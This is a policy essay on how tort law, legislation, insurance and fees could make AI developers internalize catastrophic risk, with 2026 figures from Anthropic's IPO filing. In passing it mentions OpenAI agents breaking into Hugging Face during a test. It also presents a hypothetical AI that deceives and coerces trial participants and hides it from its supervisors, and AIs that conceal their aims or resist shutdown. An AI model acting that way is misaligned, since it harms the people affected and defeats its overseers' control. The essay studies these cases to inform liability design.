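Strict liability requires people to pay for harm they cause, even if they were not careless. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil names the need to prove negligence and the limits on punitive damages as the two main failings of current law. He wants courts or legislatures to treat training and deploying advanced AI as abnormally dangerous, a category that traditionally includes blasting with explosives. Claimants would no longer need to prove that the developer was careless, but would still have to prove causation and a compensable harm.

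Existing precedents make it doubtful that judges would agree. Courts have generally refused to apply the category of abnormally dangerous activities to people who sell dangerous things, such as guns, rather than use them. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, also excludes activities in common use. As more companies build models with dangerous capabilities, developers will find it easier to claim that exception.

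Whether strict liability would be desirable depends partly on how much of a product's benefit the developer receives. Under the previous section's formula, a firm that paid for all the harm but kept only 2 percent of the benefit would accept a fiftieth of the best level of risk, and might withhold useful products. Ramakrishnan objects to strict liability on these grounds, giving the example of a chatbot that refuses to explain safe doses of a common medicine because its developer would have to pay whenever a user misused the answer.

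Weil would correct the imbalance by subsidizing the benefits separately. Ramakrishnan doubts that this would work, since a general subsidy gives the developer no extra reason to answer the question about medicine. The subsidy would have to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, which no government is likely to manage. This problem is serious for everyday harms but matters less in a race to release a model first, where much of the developer's gain is taken from rivals and its share of the benefit may be well above 2 percent.

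Strict liability can also weaken the incentive for care when the damage would exceed everything the firm owns. Suppose a firm worth less than $1 trillion can choose between a 1 percent risk of doing $1 trillion of damage and a 1 percent risk of doing $5 trillion. Under strict liability it loses everything in either disaster, so it has no financial reason to prefer the smaller one. A negligence rule could give it a reason, because a jury might find it not liable if it had chosen the safer option.

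Product liability makes a seller pay for harm from a defective product, in some cases without proof of carelessness. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal trial court in Florida held that a chatbot was a product, but state courts have not settled the question for software. The claim also requires a sale or other commercial distribution, so it would not cover a stolen model or one that escapes during internal use. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so a product claim over that attack would probably fail, but a negligence claim could go ahead.

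### Legislation in the United States and Europe

Illinois Senate Bill 3444, which OpenAI backed and Anthropic opposed, would have protected developers from liability for "critical harms." PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026) describes OpenAI's support as a shift, because until then the company had mostly defended itself against restrictive bills.

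The text of the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, defines a critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion of property damage. A frontier model must have caused it or materially enabled it in one of two ways:

- through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- by acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it

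The protection covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations or more than $100 million worth of computing. To qualify, the developer must not have caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, and must have published a safety protocol, followed it before release, and published a transparency report. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the EU's safety requirements for general-purpose AI, or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models.

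Under these terms, a merely careless developer would owe nothing for a critical harm. The protocol must describe the developer's tests and risk thresholds, but the bill sets no minimum for either, so a developer could write an undemanding protocol and follow it. Because of the cutoff, such a developer could owe damages if its model killed 99 people but not if it killed 100.

The bill did not become law in the spring session. After several deadline extensions, the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22 (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*, 2026). Legislators instead passed a frontier AI bill that requires yearly outside audits. State officials would enforce it, and private people could not sue under it (McDermott, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*). The audits could still raise q indirectly, by giving juries a record of what careful developers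 do. Another proposal, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, would set rules for product liability suits against AI developers, including suits over defective design and inadequate warnings.

A California law already bars defendants from arguing that they are not liable because the AI acted autonomously. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would create a federal right to sue AI developers on product liability principles. The bill would raise q, but a federal safety law could also lower q if judges read it as replacing state tort claims. Weil told Filan that any such law should state expressly that those claims survive. The American Law Institute, which publishes the Restatements, has begun a project on AI liability. The ALI Adviser's *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* lists Ramakrishnan as one of the project's reporters, so his preference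 for negligence may influence judges.

The European Union has gone further towards strict liability. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market after December 9, 2026. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product and makes manufacturers pay for harm from defects even if nobody proves they were careless. If the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. A manufacturer also cannot reduce what it owes because a third party contributed to the harm, which would help the victims of a criminal who exploited a defective safeguard.

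But only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury, and damage to property or data not used purely for work. If an AI agent shut down thousands of companies, the directive would not cover most of the loss. In many cases a manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defense.

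The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make carelessness and causation easier to prove. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The national laws of the 27 member states therefore still govern claims based on carelessness.

### Estimates of q

The table applies the formula to current American law. The chances of liability and the shares of the award are rough judgments based on the precedents above, because there are no verdicts to calculate them from.

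| Case | Chance of liability | Share of award | Compensable harm | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion accident, developer's own agents | 70% | 100% | 80% | 0.56 |
| $20 billion accident, criminal user | 30% | 50% | 80% | 0.12 |
| $16 trillion disaster, developer's own agents | 70% | 100% | 30% | 0.21 |
| $16 trillion disaster, criminal user | 30% | 50% | 30% | 0.045 |
| Human extinction | 0% | – | – | 0 |

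The figures for the accident assume that most of the harm is injury and property damage. If it were mostly lost business, as in the CrowdStrike outage, the law might require compensation for only 20 percent of it, and q for the developer's own agents would fall from 0.56 to 0.14. For the $16 trillion disaster, at a q of 0.21, the developer would owe about $3.4 trillion. That is more than twice the valuation OpenAI is seeking, so the firm would be unable to pay all it legally owed.

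After an extinction there are no claimants and no courts, so q is zero under any liability rule. A developer would internalize this risk through the courts only if the courts could charge for it beforehand.

### Weil's proposal to charge for near misses

Weil proposes to do this with punitive damages, which a court adds to victims' compensation. When an AI system causes a harm small enough for the developer to pay for, the court would consider how much worse it could have been and make the developer also pay for the risk it had run of an uninsurable catastrophe, one too large for any insurer or company to cover.

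Suppose an AI system causes a $10 million accident, and accidents of this kind have a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of harm. The expected uninsurable loss is $100 million, so the court would order that much in punitive damages on top of $10 million in compensation. Over 10,000 such accidents, developers would pay about $1 trillion in punitive damages, which equals the cost of the one catastrophe that nobody could collect for. With compensation alone, a developer would pay $10 million per accident, or 9 percent of the average harm of about $110 million.

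Weil gives the example of an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it has trouble recruiting honestly, it deceives and coerces people into joining and hides this from its supervisors. The drug does $100,000 of harm to each of 100 participants. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried the 0.2 percent chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe mentioned earlier, an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

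In this example, though, the 0.2 percent is the risk of deploying the system, and many deployments would never lead to a lawsuit. If only one in ten did, a developer deciding whether to deploy would expect to pay $200 million in punitive damages, not $2 billion. To make the developer account for the whole risk, the court would have to award $20 billion, or awards in several cases would have to add up to that amount. Weil discusses spreading the punitive damages across the cases that reach court, and he would make them larger for accidents whose prevention would also reduce the uninsurable risk.

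### Who would set the probability

A jury would have to decide how likely the catastrophe was. Weil expects each side to call experts, as in other technical cases, and the jury to choose between them. The jury would need to estimate only the risk that the developer should have seen when it deployed this system, not the chance that AI ever causes extinction. The accident itself is some evidence of that risk. Weil adds that regulators need similar estimates to decide how strict to be, and must make them before anything has gone wrong.

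He also argues that awards only need to roughly follow the risk, as long as juries don't consistently err in one direction. This works for small random errors, but experts' estimates of extinction risk differ by much more. Suppose half the juries accept a probability of 1 in 10,000 and the other half 1 in 10 million. The average award would be half what it should be if the higher figure is correct, and 500 times too high if the lower one is.

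Juries would also have to put a dollar value on the catastrophe. Weil described to Filan a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. At the American value of $10 million per life, the risk of killing a million people comes to $1 billion. The risk of extinction adds $82 billion if every life has that value, or $14 billion if the value varies with income. Most of the award would depend on which valuation the jury used, a moral choice that existing law does not settle.

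Estimates of this kind could also discourage developers from looking for danger, because an internal memo that put the risk at 1 in 10,000 would be valuable evidence for a claimant. Ramakrishnan warns that any liability gives companies a reason not to investigate or disclose the harm they may do. He suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that lose a case after failing to look for such harms or to hire independent investigators.

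### Constitutional limits

Courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which claimants could seldom prove after an AI accident. Weil says that either state courts or legislatures could drop this requirement. Neither could remove the limits that the US Supreme Court bases on the constitutional guarantee of due process. In 2003 the Court held that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be acceptable. The $100 million award above is ten times the compensation, and the award in the clinical trial is 200 times.

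Weil notes that some precedents support punitive damages many times the compensation. In 1993 the Supreme Court upheld a punitive award 526 times the compensation, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done much more harm than it did. But in 2007 it ruled that a jury may not punish a defendant for injuring people outside the lawsuit. Nearly all the victims of a hypothetical catastrophe would be outside the lawsuit, so a large punitive award for a near miss would face a serious challenge on appeal.

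### Whether near misses would come first

The proposal depends on small accidents happening before large ones. Weil accepts that it works badly if developers are confident that small accidents are unlikely. An AI system that hid its aims until it could do great damage would cause no earlier accidents for the courts to punish. He also concedes that the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents may do little to prevent catastrophes. For instance, a developer could stop its agents from deceiving trial participants without making them any less likely to resist being shut down. Weil sees no strong reason to expect either problem, but there is little evidence on either.

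Someone must also be willing to sue and go to trial. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle *Garcia* and four related cases, and a settlement produces no jury finding about risk. The attack on Hugging Face looks like the sort of near miss Weil has in mind, but Hugging Face's buyer, Nvidia, sells chips to AI developers and may not want to sue a large customer.

### Liability or regulation

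Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), debating Weil in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, gave tort law a secondary role. As Weil summarizes their view, it should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation exists, because it cannot deal adequately with very large harms and may develop too slowly. They also worried that strict liability would hold back innovation and that some developers would ignore the threat of lawsuits.

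Weil replied that regulators know less about frontier models than the companies do, and that nobody can yet write rules that would make very capable systems safe. Strict liability would push developers to search for new safety methods, while a rule would only make them adopt known ones. He agreed that courts may be too slow, so he wants legislatures to set the liability rules in advance.

Ramakrishnan has since argued more strongly for regulation. In September 2024 he wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that detailed rules might be premature and that the United States should build on tort law instead. By 2026 he thought highly dangerous capabilities were emerging and that the law should require developers to investigate and reduce risks before any harm occurs, with independent parties checking their work.

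Even Weil would not rely on liability for everything. He imagines that Meta releases a model for anyone to download and Chinese labs learn enough from it to catch up. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead and releases a system that causes harm. Meta's release contributed to the harm, but no court would plausibly hold Meta liable.

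## How much the developer and its insurers could pay

A court can award victims trillions of dollars, but they will collect only what the developer and its insurers can pay. A firm with $100 billion can therefore treat a $1 trillion judgment as a $100 billion one when it decides how much to spend on safety.

### How a shortage of assets reduces care

Steven Shavell, a legal economist at Harvard, analyzed this effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A firm has assets y and might cause harm h. If it spends x on care, the probability of an accident is p(x), which falls as x rises. Under strict liability the firm pays for the whole harm if it can and otherwise loses everything it has, so it chooses the x that minimizes

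x + p(x) × min(y, h)

where min(y, h) is the smaller of the two amounts. The best spending for society minimizes x + p(x) × h. The two differ whenever the harm is larger than the firm's assets.

Suppose a firm that spends x on care has an accident with probability p(x) = 0.05 × e^(−x/s), where s is $1 billion. If the firm spends nothing, the risk is 5 percent, and each further $1 billion of care removes about 63 percent of the remaining risk. The accident would do $1 trillion of harm, and the firm has $100 billion.

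Extra care is worth buying until one more dollar of it lowers the expected loss by exactly one dollar. One more dollar lowers the probability by p(x)/s, so spending should stop where p(x)/s × loss = 1. This gives

p(x) = s / loss and x = s × ln(0.05 × loss / s)

A catastrophe would cost society $1 trillion, so the best level of risk is 0.1 percent, which costs $3.9 billion to reach. The firm can lose only $100 billion, so it spends $1.6 billion, or 41 percent of the best amount, and stops at a risk of 1 percent, ten times the best level. It saves $2.3 billion on care, but the total expected harm, including its own, rises from $1 billion to $10 billion.

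With this risk curve, a firm that can lose at most a tenth of the harm leaves ten times the best level of risk, as long as it spends anything on safety. Other curves give other ratios. For example, if one cheap precaution removed nearly all the risk, even a firm with few assets would pay for it.

### Why negligence can work at lower assets

Shavell also found that a negligence rule can make a firm take full care when strict liability would not. Suppose the court sets the required care at the best level, $3.9 billion. A firm that spends this much owes nothing after an accident, so its total cost is $3.9 billion. But a firm with $100 billion would still choose to be careless, because spending $1.6 billion on care and taking a 1 percent chance of losing its $100 billion has an expected total cost of only $2.6 billion.

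Carelessness costs a richer firm more. That cost reaches $3.9 billion when the firm has about $368 billion, and any firm with more than that takes the required care. Under strict liability, a firm would take that much care only if it had the full $1 trillion. This is because meeting the standard removes the firm's entire liability, whereas more care under strict liability only makes the loss less likely.

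| Firm's assets | Spending under strict liability | Remaining risk | Spending under negligence | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $0 | 5% | $0 | 5% |
| $100 billion | $1.6 billion | 1% | $1.6 billion | 1% |
| $400 billion | $3.0 billion | 0.25% | $3.9 billion | 0.1% |
| $1 trillion | $3.9 billion | 0.1% | $3.9 billion | 0.1% |

A court could get the $100 billion firm to take more care by setting a lower standard. The firm would meet any standard that required it to spend $2.6 billion or less, and spending the full $2.6 billion would leave a risk of 0.37 percent instead of 1 percent. But these results assume that a court knows what adequate care costs and can tell whether the firm took it, which is doubtful while the standard for frontier models is unsettled.

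### Firms that spend their assets or fear for their future

In *Bankruptcy and Care Choice* (1990), the economist Randolph Beard pointed out that a firm pays for care with money that victims would otherwise take if it went bankrupt. If the firm has a 50 percent chance of going bankrupt, a dollar of care costs its owners only 50 cents on average, so they may buy too much care. Trout notes, following Shavell, that this discount hardly matters when accidents are unlikely, and in the example above it is one cent on the dollar. Spending on care also leaves the firm with slightly less to lose. The two effects nearly cancel, so the firm still spends about $1.6 billion.

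Future profits make a much larger difference for AI developers. Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric (2017) study firms that would lose future profits if they went bankrupt. If the firm with $100 billion also expected future profits worth $300 billion, it would act like a firm with $400 billion and reduce the risk to 0.25 percent. With future profits worth $900 billion, it would take full care, even though victims could still seize only $100 billion. Most of a leading developer's value comes from profits it has not yet made, so counting only its cash understates its incentive to be careful.

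This protection weakens if the firm might fail for other reasons. If the owners have $1.5 trillion at stake but see a 20 percent chance that computing bills will bankrupt the firm, they have only $1.2 trillion of expected value to lose in an accident. A developer close to bankruptcy may prefer a dangerous early release, because its owners have little left to lose and would gain if the release succeeded.

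### Evidence from Texas oil wells

The best field evidence on these effects comes from oil and gas. An operator in Texas has to plug its wells when they stop producing, but a bankrupt operator leaves the job to the state. In the early 2000s Texas began to require operators to post bonds. Before then, most could pay a small yearly fee instead. The bonds had face values between $25,000 and $250,000, depending on the number of wells. The company that issues the bond has to pay if the operator fails to clean up, so it charges risky operators more or turns them away.

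Judson Boomhower's *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019) studies the effects of the change. About 6 percent of producers left the industry. Most were small, and many had poor environmental records. The smaller firms that stayed produced less oil, while the largest firms hardly changed. Pollution problems among small firms fell sharply, and most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. One would expect this pattern if the small firms had been ignoring costs they could escape through bankruptcy.

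The Texas bonds worked partly because plugging a well is a familiar job with a known price. A company issuing a bond for an AI catastrophe would have no such price to go by.

Large companies can also move dangerous work into small ones to avoid liability. *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-Term Hazards* (Ringleb and Wiggins, 1990) found that hazardous industries had gained unusually many small firms since the 1960s, which suggests that companies were doing this. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind through subsidiaries, and American courts seldom make a parent company pay a subsidiary's debts. Victims might therefore be unable to reach all of Alphabet's $4 trillion unless a court found Alphabet itself at fault.

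### A $20 billion bill in late 2026

In his 2025 article on insurance, Trout judged that a $20 billion liability would not bankrupt the large technology companies but might bankrupt start-ups. He therefore thought that developers' inability to pay was a smaller distortion than others, such as the race for market share and the overconfidence of founders.

Past accidents support the first half of this judgment. BP's 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico cost it about $65 billion, and BP survived. The second half is now out of date for at least one start-up, Anthropic. On October 26, 2026, it published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which American companies file before selling shares to the public. At the end of June it held more cash than any non-bank company except Google and Berkshire Hathaway, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly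 strong* (2026).

The shares began trading on November 19. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) gives these figures:

- Anthropic held $131.8 billion of cash and short-term investments on September 30.
- The offering raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and a private sale to technology companies raised another $26 billion.
- At $83 a share, the company was worth about $1.1 trillion on the shares already issued, or $1.5 trillion including those it has promised to employees, noteholders and others.

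Anthropic could therefore have about $239 billion in cash, before subtracting fees, spending since September and the share of the proceeds that went to founders and other sellers. A $20 billion liability would take about a twelfth of that. OpenAI has not published comparable accounts, but the new funding it sought in September, at least $30 billion, would alone cover the liability. A smaller developer that has raised only a few billion dollars would still go bankrupt.

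At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, rather than February's $380 billion, the most Anthropic's owners could lose rises from 2.4 percent to 9.4 percent of the cost of a $16 trillion disaster. The firm in Shavell's model would then leave the risk at about eleven times the best level, even if it were certain to owe damages for the whole disaster.

### Commitments that compete for the cash

Anthropic has promised most of its future income to the companies that supply its computing power. Its contractual obligations came to $895.4 billion as of November 2, and National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in expected payments under contracts with no fixed amount. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) gives a total of $900.9 billion as of a slightly later date, with about half due by the end of 2030.

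Anthropic must pay $69.8 billion in the next twelve months. That is about a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter, and it had an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. Its cash could cover a year of these bills, but many of its contracts require fixed payments, while its customers pay only for what they use. Anthropic has agreed to pay Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi. Its contracts with SpaceXAI total up to $120.5 billion, or about $3.1 billion a month at full capacity (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026)).

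If an accident drove away customers, Anthropic would still owe these payments. Even without an accident, slower growth could strain its cash and raise the risk of default, as the company warns (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Blackstone, an investment firm, expects rating agencies to rate Anthropic's debt one notch below investment grade, according to Digitec's *Anthropic's Q3 figures show a slowdown in growth* (2026).

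The reported loss of $104 billion for the first nine months of 2026 has much less bearing on what Anthropic could pay. It comes mainly from an accounting charge on convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares. The company recorded the charge because the notes became more valuable as it did. Once the notes convert, their holders become shareholders, who collect only after the victims of an accident have been paid.

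### What victims could collect from Anthropic

The table takes the damages from the earlier estimates of q and compares them with what Anthropic has.

| Case | Damages owed | Part payable from $239 billion of cash | Part payable if the firm kept its $1.5 trillion value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion accident, developer's own agents | $11.2 billion | All | All |
| $20 billion accident, criminal user | $2.4 billion | All | All |
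| $16 trillion disaster, developer's own agents | $3.4 trillion | 7% | 45% |
| $16 trillion disaster, criminal user | $720 billion | 33% | All |

To pay from its market value, Anthropic would have to sell new shares or hand the company over to the victims. The last column overstates what either would provide, because investors would not pay $1.5 trillion for a company that had just caused a disaster. If the company lost four-fifths of its value, $300 billion would remain, or 1.9 percent of the cost of the $16 trillion disaster.

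Lost business and court judgments would both come out of the owners' $1.5 trillion. If departing customers and government bans destroyed $1.2 trillion of it, a court could take at most the remaining $300 billion. Liability would therefore give the firm little extra reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin its business anyway. It would matter more for a disaster the business could survive, for instance because customers blamed a criminal user and not the developer.

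### Where victims rank among creditors

If the firm goes bankrupt in the United States, lenders with collateral collect first, out of the assets pledged to them. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by some wages and taxes. Accident victims are general unsecured creditors, like bondholders without collateral and suppliers whose contracts the firm has broken. All of them normally receive the same fraction of what the firm owes them. Shareholders get whatever remains, which is often nothing.

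Suppose Anthropic owes $720 billion to victims of a disaster and has only its $239 billion of cash. If its suppliers claimed the full $895 billion, every creditor would get about 15 percent of what it was owed, and the victims would collect $107 billion instead of $239 billion. The suppliers would probably claim less, because they would have to deduct any income from renting their chips to someone else, though chips might not rent for much after an AI disaster.

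A bankrupt firm can also keep operating while it works out a plan to repay its creditors. Anthropic would earn nothing without computing power, so it would need to keep some of its contracts for it. American law requires a bankrupt firm that keeps a contract to pay what it already owes under that contract. Those suppliers would therefore recover more of what they are owed than the victims would.

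The California utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 over wildfires its equipment had started. It promised victims $13.5 billion, about half in its own shares, and the trust that manages the money has paid them about 70 percent of their approved claims. Victims of an AI developer might also receive shares, whose value would depend on how well the company that harmed them recovered.

Punitive damages rank even lower, because a firm that closes and sells its assets pays them only after paying ordinary creditors in full. This matters little for Weil's proposal while the accidents are small and the developer is solvent. But a fragile start-up could cause several near misses and go bankrupt without paying for the extra risk.

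The order in which victims and lenders are paid makes no difference to the owners, who lose everything regardless, but it affects how closely lenders watch the firm. In *Limited Liability, Tort Victims, and Creditors* (1991), David Leebron argued that victims should collect before lenders. Lenders would then have more to lose from an accident and, unlike victims, could charge a reckless developer higher interest or refuse to lend to it.

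### Insurance limits and AI exclusions

Insurance could give victims more money than the developer has, but Anthropic warns in its S-1 that the insurance industry as a whole may lack "sufficient capacity or expertise" to cover a catastrophe (quoted in National Law Review, *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*). The company adds that it may be unable to buy cover for some AI risks at a reasonable price, or at all.

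Existing policies are small. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* reports that people who knew OpenAI's policy disagreed about its size. One figure was up to $300 million, but another person put it much lower. Even $300 million would cover 1.5 percent of a $20 billion accident. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for companies that provide models. He was most worried about one mistake harming many customers, because an insurer can absorb many separate accidents more easily than one that triggers all its policies at once.

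Anthropic settled a copyright case for $1.5 billion, which its insurance did not fully cover (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). It has also agreed to indemnify some business partners for their losses, with no upper limit. After a large accident, these partners could claim against the company alongside the victims.

Insurers are writing broad AI exclusions into ordinary policies and selling separate policies for AI. National Law Review compares this with the history of cyber insurance. Insurers first covered hacking by accident, under policies that did not mention it, then excluded it and sold separate cover. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, the cyber market took about twenty years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to verify how secure their customers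 were. CSIS proposes that the government collect reports of AI incidents, as it does for aviation, so that insurers have some data.

Insurance can also make a developer less careful. If a law required the firm with $100 billion to insure the full $1 trillion of harm, its spending on care would depend on how the insurer set the premium. If the insurer can observe the firm's care and charges the expected loss, the premium falls by a dollar for each dollar that care takes off the expected harm, and the firm spends the best amount, $3.9 billion. If the premium is the same whatever the firm does, the firm gains nothing from care, so it spends nothing and leaves a risk of 5 percent. Trout adds that a judgment-proof firm has no reason to buy this cover voluntarily, because the cover would be for damages the firm could never be made to pay.

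### The nuclear model

The United States has required insurance for catastrophes at nuclear power plants since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each large reactor site carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the large reactors pay up to about $166 million for each reactor they own. Together, these two layers provide about $16 billion. The owners owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider further compensation.

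A pool of this size for AI would pay for 80 percent of the $20 billion accident and 0.1 percent of the $16 trillion disaster. But if six developers shared the pool equally, the one that caused the harm would pay only about $2.7 billion, or 13 percent of the cost of the smaller accident. Without the scheme, a firm like Anthropic could pay for all of it. In the disaster, the cap would reduce the most a court could make that developer pay from 9.4 percent of the cost to less than 0.02 percent.

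The nuclear model therefore makes payment more certain for victims of a moderate accident but protects the developer from the largest claims. A version for AI could keep the shared pool and drop the cap. Price-Anderson also stops operators from using most legal defenses after a serious accident, and a similar rule would make an AI developer more likely to owe damages.

Shared payments may still improve safety, because each firm loses money when another has an accident. After Three Mile Island, nuclear operators set up an organization to inspect one another's plants. Trout proposes that the law require a few major AI developers to insure their catastrophic risks, preferably through a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. He would bar them from using insurers owned by a single developer, because the risk would stay with that developer. If six developers each put in $10 billion, the mutual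 could cover the $20 billion accident three times over, but only 0.4 percent of the losses from the disaster.

### Making the other developers pay

Friedman's shared residual liability would make the other frontier developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. OpenAI, Anthropic and Alphabet are together worth about $6.9 trillion, which is about twice the $3.4 trillion of damages for a disaster that a developer's own agents caused, and 43 percent of the total cost. They could raise much less than that, because a disaster on this scale would depress their shares and all three would be trying to sell assets at the same time.

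The scheme would increase what the responsible developer's rivals have to pay. The developer's own share would stay the same, since it already loses everything. If Anthropic caused the disaster and could contribute its full $1.5 trillion, OpenAI and Alphabet would owe the other $1.9 trillion. If a release by Anthropic added 0.2 percentage points to the chance of disaster, their combined expected loss would rise by about $3.7 billion. That would give them good reason to demand an inspection, but they would need some power to act on the findings. They might use that power to delay a competitor's safe product, and antitrust law may restrict how closely the firms can cooperate.

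### Catastrophe bonds

A developer could also raise money through catastrophe bonds. Investors put up cash in return for a high rate of interest. If a specified disaster happens, they lose some or all of the cash, which pays for the damage. The money is in a separate account, so the bonds still pay if the developer and its insurers go bankrupt.

Investors worldwide held roughly $60 billion of catastrophe bonds at the end of 2025, mostly for storms and earthquakes. A market of the same size for AI catastrophe bonds would cover the $20 billion accident three times over, but less than 0.4 percent of the $16 trillion disaster. Investors like these bonds partly because hurricanes do not usually coincide with stock market crashes. A major AI disaster probably would coincide with a crash, so investors would charge more to cover it.

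The interest rate on a developer's bonds could also encourage care. If a developer issues $50 billion of bonds and investors see a 0.2 percent chance each year of losing all of it, the expected loss is $100 million a year. Investors in remote risks often want several times the expected loss in extra interest, so a developer that convinced them it had halved the risk might save a few hundred million dollars a year. That is a real incentive, but it is small compared with the $2.7 billion of revenue that OpenAI earns in two weeks.

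None of this works for extinction. Mowshowitz remarks in thezvi that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone. Investors therefore have no reason to charge extra for that risk.

### A fee before the catastrophe

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that developers pay the government a fee before each training run for a model above a certain size. The fee would be based on the expected harm, and the government would cover the damages from a disaster. A firm with $100 billion could not pay for a $1 trillion catastrophe, but it could pay $1 billion for a 0.1 percent chance of one. If the fee fell as the firm reduced the risk, the firm would have as much reason to be careful as if it could pay the full damages.

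Governments have charged such fees before. In the nuclear program, the indemnity fee depended on a plant's maximum power output, so an operator could not lower it by running the plant more safely. Trout would base the fee on a regular survey of experts, including the developers. Experts would earn more for answers that turn out to be more common than the respondents predicted, under a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. In theory, an expert then earns the most by answering honestly, if most others do too.

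Developers would want to understate the risk, since a lower estimate means a lower fee. Trout suggests leaving out a developer's own answer when setting its fee and filling most of the panel with independent experts. The scoring method only compares the experts with one another, so it would not correct an error that most of them shared. He also recommends making the fee depend on the amount of computing used, adjusted for better algorithms. Unless the survey also rated each firm's safeguards, this fee would have the same weakness as the nuclear fee, and a firm could pay less only by training a smaller model.

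In principle, the fee could raise the internalized share to 1 for the $16 trillion disaster. At a marginal risk of 0.2 percentage points, the fee would be $32 billion, which Anthropic could pay from its cash. The fee would have less effect if owners expected a bailout, because a bailout that left shareholders with some of their wealth would reduce what they stood to lose. Trout argues that a government cannot credibly promise to let a critical industry fail.

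The fee can also cover extinction risk, because the government collects it in advance. Trout notes that governments too are judgment-proof against existential risks, so the promise to compensate victims would be worthless, but the fee would still work as a tax. If extinction is valued as a $14 quadrillion loss, a developer would owe $14 billion for a training run that added a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, and $140 billion, more than half of Anthropic's cash, for one that added a one-in-100,000 chance. A run that added 0.2 percentage points of risk would incur a fee of $28 trillion, which no developer could pay, so the fee would amount to a ban on the run.

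## How much of the loss reaches shareholders, founders and managers

A catastrophe could destroy all $1.5 trillion of Anthropic's value, but none of the people who choose a release date would bear that whole loss. They own different amounts and kinds of stock, and some own none.

### A capped loss and an open-ended gain

Under limited liability, a person who pays $100 for stock risks $100 and no more, as Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) put it in *Limited Liability and the Corporation*. The shareholder's possible gain has no such limit. Managers and other workers don't have to pay the company's debts either.

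Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can release a model that has a 90 percent chance of adding $100 billion to its value and a 10 percent chance of doing $5 trillion of harm. If the harm happens, the victims take everything the company has and the shares become worthless. The expected values are

shareholders: 0.9 × $100 billion − 0.1 × $1 trillion = −$10 billion

society: 0.9 × $100 billion − 0.1 × $5 trillion = −$410 billion

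Suppose a release earns shareholders $100 billion if it causes no harm and loses them $1 trillion if it does. They gain on average if the chance of harm is below 9.1 percent, but society gains only if it is below 2.0 percent. At 5 percent, the release earns shareholders an average of $45 billion and costs society an average of $155 billion.

These limits assume that only the shareholders benefit. If customers gained another $400 billion, society's limit would equal the shareholders' limit of 9.1 percent, and if customers gained more, shareholders would be too cautious. But if half of the $100 billion came from rivals' sales and customers gained nothing, society's limit would be only 1.0 percent.

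### The same bet for different owners

Dividing a company among more owners doesn't change the highest chance of disaster each would accept. Someone with a thousandth of the shares gets a thousandth of the gain and a thousandth of the loss, so the limit is still 9.1 percent. The limit changes if the person has little other wealth, holds options instead of shares, or also owns shares in companies that the disaster would damage.

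Each of Anthropic's seven founders sold 3.4 million shares in the public offering and kept about 240 million, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed at just over $97 on their first day. At that price, each founder's remaining shares are worth about $23 billion. Each founder also received about $280 million, before tax, for the shares they sold.

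Economists often assume that each doubling of wealth is worth the same to a person, which makes losing nearly everything very bad. On that assumption, a founder offered the bet above would accept at most a 2.1 percent chance of harm. This is close to society's limit only by coincidence. If the harm were $50 trillion, society's limit would fall to 0.2 percent, while the founder's would stay at 2.1 percent. Selling shares also makes the founder less cautious, and one who had already sold half would accept up to a 6.6 percent chance.

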